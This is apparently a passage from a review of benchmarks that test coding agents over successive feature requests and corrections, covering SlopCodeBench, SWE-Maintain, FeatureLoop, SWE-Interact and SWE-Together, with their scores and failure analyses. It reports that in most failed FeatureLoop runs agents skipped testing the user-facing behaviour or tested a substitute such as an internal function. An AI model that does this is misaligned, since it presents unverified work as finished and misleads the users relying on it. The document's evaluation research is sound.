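| Plain prompt | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Anti-slop | 9.2 | 24.0 | 63.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plan-first | 8.2 | 24.0 | 67.3 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On average across the three models in this trial, the quality prompts made the code cleaner at the start, but it then got worse at about the same rate as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish with the anti-slop prompt. Both prompts raised costs and lowered the average strict rate. Some of the improvement in the scores was to be expected, because the anti-slop prompt names several of the faults they measure.

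*Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper*, a blog post about the paper's first version, argues that these conditions don't resemble careful development with AI. The agent loses its earlier reasoning between checkpoints, so it can't tell which design choices were deliberate. It also gets no guidance on architecture, and no person reviews its work. The post accepts that the code deteriorates under these conditions but argues that this isn't much evidence about agents working with a detailed plan from a developer. It adds that a general request for clean code is no substitute for such a plan.

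Orlanski and colleagues do not appear to have replied, and the newer version keeps the same protocol. The objection to the missing guidance and review is fair, especially since the plain prompt tells the agent that nothing matters beyond the specification. The objection about lost reasoning is weaker because the agent's files persist, so it could leave itself notes on the design, as developers do for colleagues who weren't present for a decision. A run that kept the conversation would show how much the lost history matters.

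### Does untidy code fail more often?

An appendix to the paper tests whether the state of the code at one checkpoint predicts what happens at the next:

| | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Wasteful patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
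| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint succeeds, and the two components of verbosity do little better. Orlanski and colleagues tried nine versions of the erosion formula, and the strongest correlation was only −0.136. The number of lines predicts both success and cost better than any of them. Sebastian also found growth in lines of code surprisingly effective as a measure of sloppiness, though he warns that it would stop being useful if model developers optimised for it.

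Even the link with length may not be causal, because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, where the requests may also be hardest. Conversely, the table could hide a real effect of erosion within each model's own runs, because it pools different models and problems, and a capable model that writes untidy code could mask that effect.

The prompt trial avoids part of this problem because it compares the same model on the same requests. The anti-slop prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half, but the model solved fewer checkpoints. Similarly, on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50 with more reasoning effort, but its strict rate also fell, from 14.3% to 12.8%, and its cost per checkpoint quadrupled. A prompt or a reasoning setting changes more than tidiness, so these comparisons can't rule out a benefit from cleaner code. But if erosion were a major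 cause of failure, the models would probably have solved at least a few more checkpoints.

SlopCodeBench is therefore good evidence that agents tend to write increasingly complex and repetitive code. It has not shown that this makes their next change more likely to fail. The code may still be harder for people to read and review, which the benchmark doesn't test.

### Scoring maintainability by later changes

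SWE-CI, a benchmark from March 2026, measures maintainability by later test results. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, explain that the agent makes a long series of edits, and a high pass rate in the later stages counts as evidence that its early decisions were sound. Later test results are closer to what developers care about than a count of branches or duplicated lines. Orlanski and colleagues object that the tasks come from the histories of existing public projects, so the agent inherits a human design and may have seen the code in training. A low pass rate in the later stages is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect poor early code or hard later tasks.

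To separate the two, Patel and colleagues gave agents the same tasks on human-written and agent-written code. They took the tasks from collections of real bug reports and feature requests, each with the developers' solution and tests. For each task, they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and had an agent write them again. They kept the new code only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and did not already solve the task. The agent then attempted the task separately on each version.

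Across four models and four collections, models succeeded less often on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, more often in three and equally often in one. The largest drop was for GLM-4.7, from 45.2% to 32.0%. The two attempts had different outcomes in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of these only the attempt on human code succeeded. Chance would produce a roughly even split, so the disadvantage is probably real. Part of it could come from training data, since a model that has memorized the developers' published fix can apply it more easily to the developers' own code.

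Small differences in how the agent's code checked its input and handled errors were the clearest predictors of which cases went wrong, while standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain them. Code with these differences had passed the existing tests, and the differences caused trouble only when the next task relied on the affected behaviour. They resemble the over-guarding in the eight-turn study, where new checks rejected valid input.

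Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with longer histories in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (They are not the Pan and colleagues who wrote *When Benchmarks Talk*.) Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 series of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes starting both from the developers' code and from its own earlier work. In one series, an agent's first change split some input into lines incorrectly. The agent made the second change successfully when it started from the developers' code, but failed when it started from its own because it reused the faulty logic.

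Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. The gap grew to 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass. Most of this came from failures already present in the starting code. Two thirds of the agents' own starting versions failed an earlier test, and only 1.9% of the attempts that began from such a version passed every test.

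When the agent's code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers' (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). This seems to conflict with Patel and colleagues' result, in which the agent code had also passed its tests, but their tests of existing behaviour may have missed more of the small differences in input checks and error handling. In both studies, the clearest cause of later failures was faulty behaviour in the earlier code, and there was little sign that complexity caused them.

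This makes it more important for a coding agent to fix failed tests before the next request than to lower its erosion score. Structure may still matter, though. The developers' changes in SWE-Maintain have a median of 17 lines, and an agent makes at most two changes before the last task, so its code has little time to deteriorate. SlopCodeBench has longer histories but no tidy version of the same program for comparison. The missing experiment would reorganise an agent's program from a late checkpoint without changing its behaviour, then give the same agent the next request on both versions.

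## FeatureLoop: how much guidance an agent needs

The SWE-Maintain results suggest that a coding agent should fix test failures before it takes on the next request. FeatureLoop, which Feng and colleagues released in October 2026, measures how often agents manage this when a user tells them what is broken. As in EvoCode-Bench, the tests cover every requirement so far, but a failure doesn't end the run. The agent gets up to two reports of what is wrong before the next request arrives, whether or not the program works.

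The benchmark has 61 tasks in 34 open-source projects, including command-line tools, web services and browser applications. Each task has two to eight stages, though 33 have only two.

### New requests and corrections

Feng and colleagues separate messages into new requests, which add to what the program must do, and corrections, which report that something already requested doesn't work.

One task extends Excalidraw, an online drawing tool. It combines five feature requests from the project's public issue list into six stages:

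| Stage | What the user asks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | A "Grow" menu on a selected shape, with choices for adding a connected shape or converting the existing one |
| 2 | Choosing a new shape creates it, with an arrow attached to both shapes |
| 3 | The arrow takes a new route when the user drags either shape |
| 4 | Converting a shape keeps its text, style and arrows |
| 5 | Blur effects, on the canvas and in exported images |
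| 6 | A shape can act as a mask that cuts off whatever lies outside its outline |

Asking for arrows that follow a dragged shape is a new request. If an arrow still stays at its old position after the agent responds, the next message is a correction.

A language model, Hy4-Preview, writes the corrections, but fixed rules determine their content. Each failed check has a matching description of what a user would notice, such as blur that appears on the canvas but is missing from an exported image. Each message covers at most two such problems. Hy4-Preview is never given the reference solution, unlike the simulated expert in ConvCodeWorld.

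Before each new request, FeatureLoop's software checks whether the program already does what the user is about to ask for. The software skips the request if the program fully meets it and shortens the request if the program partly meets it. No request withdraws an earlier one, so FeatureLoop can't test for stale behaviour.

### Checking one requirement and the whole program

Let *W* be the workspace and *Q<sub>i</sub>* the set of all requirements up to stage *i*. *Z<sub>g</sub>*(*W*) is 1 if requirement *g* passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't, and *b*(*W*) is 1 if the project's original features still work. Two further values combine these results:

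$$P_i(W) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Z_g(W) = 1 \text{ for every } g \text{ in } Q_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad C_i(W) = b(W) \times P_i(W)$$

Suppose masks work at the sixth Excalidraw stage, but arrows no longer follow a dragged shape. *P*<sub>6</sub> is 0 because an earlier feature is broken, even though the newest requirement passes. If all six features work but the agent has broken an old menu entry, *P*<sub>6</sub> is 1 and *C*<sub>6</sub> is 0.

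Feng and colleagues had separate AI agents write the tests and the reference solutions from the same specification, without access to each other's work. The tests for a new requirement had to fail on the previous stage's reference solution and pass on every later one. The team also dropped any task whose complete solution appeared in the project's later history. Human reviewers then replayed each task stage by stage, and 61 of 123 candidates remained.

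### StrictPass and FDAC

StrictPass is the share of tasks in which the final program meets every requirement and keeps the original features working. It does not account for how much help the agent needed.

Feedback-Discounted Agent Completion (FDAC) takes that help into account. Each stage gets a weight *q<sub>i</sub>*:

$$q_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{works before the request, or after the first response at stage 1} \\ 0.5 & \text{works after the first response at a later stage} \\ 0.5 \times 0.4^r & \text{works after correction } r \text{ (1 or 2)} \\ 0 & \text{still fails after two corrections} \end{cases}$$

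For a task with *K* stages, the score is the geometric mean of the weights, or zero if the final program fails:

$$\text{FDAC} = \text{StrictPass} \times \left(q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_K\right)^{1/K}$$

Suppose three agents build the shop function in three stages, and all of them end with a correct program:

| | Order total | Negative prices | Discount | StrictPass | FDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
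| Agent A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.63 |
| Agent B | 1 | 0.2 (one correction) | 0.08 (two corrections) | 1 | 0.016<sup>1/3</sup> = 0.25 |
| Agent C | 1 | 0 (fixed too late) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Agent C fails to fix the check for negative prices within two corrections, but fixes it later while adding the discount. It scores zero even though it finishes with the same working program as the other agents.

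Agent A needed no corrections but scored only 0.63, because a later stage earns full weight only if the agent builds the feature before the user asks for it. This is rarely reasonable, since by Feng and colleagues' count, earlier messages gave enough information to do it safely for only 16 of the 147 later requirements. An agent that completed all 61 tasks without correction but built nothing early would have an FDAC of about 65%.

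### Results under three conditions

Twelve models did every task once under each of three conditions, all in the same harness, Claude Code. In one, the agent got every requirement upfront and had a single session. In another, it got successive requests but no corrections. The last condition added corrections. The first three columns of figures give StrictPass:

| | All upfront | Successive requests | With corrections | FDAC | Corrections per task |
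|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% | 46.5% | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 45.4% | 1.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 54.1% | 70.5% | 44.2% | 1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.6% | 57.4% | 70.5% | 40.8% | 2.07 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% | 37.1% | 2.82 |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% | 21.2% | 4.03 |
| All twelve models | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% | 39.2% | 2.35 |

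Every model improved at both steps. GPT-6 Astra came first with 44 tasks (72.1%), and four other models tied for second with 43 (70.5%). Together, those four completed 51 different tasks.

Most runs either succeeded without corrections or failed despite receiving them. In the condition with corrections, 369 of the 732 runs never triggered one, and all of these succeeded. Of the other 363, only 100 succeeded. GPT-6 Astra needed no correction in 38 of its 44 successes. This is why FDAC mostly follows the completion rate and adds less information than its formula suggests.

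With successive requests alone, 378 runs succeeded. When corrections were available, 369 runs succeeded without one and another 100 succeeded after receiving one, so the corrected runs account for nearly all the improvement. These counts don't show whether the agents needed the reports themselves or just another attempt, because no condition offered extra attempts without a report.

### Failed stages rarely recovered

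Feng and colleagues counted 733 stages at which the agent's first response failed and a correction followed. The agent recovered after one correction in 95 of these stages and after a second in 18 more, a recovery rate of 15.4%.

This figure understates how often an agent can fix a single fault. Earlier requirements still apply at later stages, so one unrepaired fault makes every later stage fail, and each counts as another failure to recover. The nine TypeScript tasks, six of which have at least five stages, produced 354 of the 733 failed stages, and only 4% of these recovered, compared with 26% on all the other tasks. An agent with more than four visible problems also can't learn about all of them from two messages, because each message describes at most two.

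Agents repaired 91 of 455 failed later requirements within two corrections, but in 19 of those 91 cases another requirement was still failing.

Agents also lost behaviour that had worked. Of the 642 cases in which a requirement passed and was tested again at a later stage, 73 (11.4%) failed a later check. GPT-6 Astra kept all 57 of its requirements, while Grok 4.6 lost 13 of 46. In a task on the chat application NextChat, Grok repaired the first stage after a correction, then introduced a crash at the second. It added profiles and themes over the next four stages without fixing the crash, and finished with one of six requirements working.

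Regressions were still a minor cause of final failure. Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that failed despite corrections and named a regression as the main cause in 13. About three quarters of the failures were caused by wrong behaviour, broken builds, or code that the user's actions never reached.

In 198 of the failed runs (75.3%), the agent had not properly tested what the user would do. It skipped the check or tested a substitute, such as an internal function that merged data correctly while the live service still used the old code. This plausibly explains why agents stop too early, but there is no matching figure for successful runs. If agents skip such checks almost as often when they succeed, this explains much less.

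The nine tasks that no model completed account for 108 of the 263 failures. Many of these tasks involve several parts of a program that hold conflicting versions of the same data. The tasks may simply be hard, though the audit of EDIT-Bench found faulty tests or instructions in most of the problems that no model could solve.

### Why did successive requests help?

Successive requests raised the success rate by 11.3 percentage points in FeatureLoop, while splitting a task lowered it in MT-Sec and in the study by Laban and colleagues. Several features of FeatureLoop might explain the difference, but its three conditions can isolate the effects of only some of them.

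Extra working time is one possible explanation for the gains from successive requests. An agent given every request upfront decides when to stop and never returns to the code, while an agent given successive requests returns to it at every stage. Average use rose from 6.9 million tokens per run with upfront requests to 12.1 million with successive ones. But the models that used the most extra tokens didn't gain the most. GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many tokens and gained 9.8 points, and Grok 4.6 gained the same amount with 19% more. Token counts are a rough measure of work because an agent also spends tokens rereading a long conversation. A better test would give the upfront condition just as many turns, with the added messages only asking the agent to check its work. Without that test, FeatureLoop's results can't separate the effect of extra time from that of smaller steps.

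The agents had the same tools in all three conditions, so tools alone can't explain the 11.3-point difference. Tools might help explain why the result differs from that of Laban and colleagues, whose models couldn't run their programs. But the agents in MT-Sec had tools and lost more than the models without tools.

The study can't show whether the agent's own earlier code helped or hindered it, because both conditions with successive requests keep the agent's files and conversation, and neither resets the project to a reference solution.

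Adapting the requests to the agent's progress probably had little effect. Only 3.5% of stages already worked before the user asked for them, so the software rarely skipped a request. Shortening requests that the program partly met could have had a larger effect.

The most plausible explanation is that a FeatureLoop request describes behaviour the agent can build and test right away, and later requests add to it. An agent that builds the Grow menu correctly has no wrong guess to undo when the user asks for connected shapes, unlike a model that guessed wrong from one of Laban and colleagues' vague first messages. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

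Smaller steps may also simply be easier. Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026), in *SWE-DIVE*, raise this possibility about their benchmark, which splits existing tasks into smaller ones that a simulated user requests. Their pilot had only 11 tasks, too few to settle the question.

### SWE-Interact: a busy user who starts vague

Successive requests may not help agents even when they have tools, a persistent workspace and adapted messages. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents all three and much more working time, but the best models solved about half as many tasks.

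Raghavendra and colleagues took 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks and gave the full instructions to a second language model, which plays the user. The agent has to get the requirements from this simulated user, which is modelled on the "expert nitpicker" of SWE-chat. The user opens with a short, vague request, approves any reasonable plan, and then inspects the agent's files with its own read-only tools. It points out one problem at a time until it is satisfied. The final program is judged correct or incorrect by the tests or scoring criteria of the benchmark the task came from.

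They tried two models in the role of the nitpicker. They also tried a neutral user with a generic prompt, who hands over the requirements when the agent asks. All figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| | Full task in one prompt | Neutral user | Nitpicker played by Opus 4.7 | Nitpicker played by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 29.3 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
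| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that working with a user is a separate skill from solving a complete task. The results with the neutral user cast some doubt on this. In the published example, the neutral user gives nearly the whole specification in its opening message, yet Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 solved about 40% fewer tasks with this user than with the full prompt. Most of the drop seen with the nitpicker therefore also occurs with the neutral user, so gradual disclosure is probably not the main cause of that drop.

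Part of the loss may come from details the simulated user omits when rephrasing the task. GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, and about 12% of its labels were for a requirement the user never stated. In one case, the tests called a function with one argument and required it to use a built-in list of permitted websites, but the user had asked for a function with two arguments and never mentioned a default. FeatureLoop is less prone to this problem because people reviewed its requests against the tests in advance.

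Some of the failures were the agent's fault. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. In a task on the messaging library Kombu, the user asked for a notification whenever the program cancelled a consumer (a process that receives messages). The user later asked for a way to promote one consumer over another. The agent built the promotion feature but didn't notify the consumer that lost its place.

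The choice of user simulator also changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 did better than Opus 4.8 as the agent when Opus 4.7 played the user, but worse when GPT-5.5 played the user. As the user, GPT-5.5 inspected the agents' files far more often than Opus 4.7 did and revealed the requirements over more turns. With 75 tasks and one run per combination, some of the difference is probably chance, but scores on a benchmark with a simulated user depend partly on how well the model simulates one.

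Most of this user's later messages reveal details that were part of the task from the start. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), another benchmark with simulated users, does not count revealing an omitted detail as changing a requirement. By that standard, SWE-Interact tests how well an agent discovers a fixed goal and offers little evidence about users who change their minds. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* (2025) is even more passive, supplying missing details only when the agent asks.

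### SWE-Together: replaying recorded users

The simulated user in *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026; not the SpecPath team) is based on a real one. The benchmark's 109 tasks, 48 of them from SWE-chat, were drawn from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Most sessions were unsuitable, often because the work depended on private systems or had no checkable result.

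For each task, the simulator has the original user's goals and the conditions that led to each message. After every response from the agent, it either sends a message or stays silent. Replaying the original messages in order wouldn't work, because a new agent may never make the mistakes the user complained about. If the real user objected to an unrelated change, for example, the simulator should object only if the new agent makes one too.

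A language-model judge inspects the final code, can run it, and scores it against a weighted list of goals. A score of at least 0.85 counts as a success. A separate measure, User Correction, counts how often the user had to put the agent right:

$$\text{User Correction} = \text{explicit corrections} + 0.2 \times \text{hints that something is wrong}$$

A session with two explicit corrections and one sceptical question has a User Correction score of 2.2. Among the seven models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate (63%) and the lowest User Correction (1.38), while MiniMax-2.7 had the lowest success rate (40%) and the highest User Correction (2.17). Wu and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less steering. This is likely, but it is close to true by definition, since better work gives the user less to correct.

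The developers' own final code passed only about 78% of the tasks for which it was available. Some goals concern the agent's conduct, such as explaining a change to the user, which finished code can't show. SWE-Together also has no condition in which the agent gets all the requirements upfront, so it can't show whether the conversation helped or hurt.

### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

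Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. The participants chose the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulator's conversations look natural, but it doesn't show that the simulator reacts to a new agent as the original user would have.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested those reactions by replaying 89 recorded sessions with two versions of the same agent. One was instructed to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and the other to avoid them. With a good simulator, the second version should do better, measured by the goals it meets and the number of messages it needs. With SWE-Together's simulator it won 55.6% of comparisons, and with SWE-Interact's it won 50.6%, but neither result was clearly different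 from chance. With the paper's own simulator, it won 66.3%.

The simulators went wrong in different ways. In 96.1% of its replays, SWE-Together's simulator at least once let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in, often because no recorded message fitted the new situation. In 70.2% of replays, SWE-Interact's simulated user asked for work the real user had never wanted, and in 53.4% it asked for something too early. The human judges didn't notice when a simulated user let mistakes pass, perhaps because such a user can still sound natural.

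These results come from a team with a competing simulator, and a language model labelled the errors. The test also ran SWE-Interact's simulated user outside its original setting, with requirements drawn from the recordings. The figures are therefore more reliable for identifying typical errors than for ranking the published benchmarks.

FeatureLoop's fixed rules avoid most of these errors, since each correction has to match a failed check and all agents face the same policy. This makes its scores easier to compare, but its rule-based user is more reliable than real users, who overlook faults, misdescribe them, and sometimes reverse their requests. Real users can also keep asking for fixes after the second correction, so some of the 263 failed runs might have succeeded with a more persistent user.
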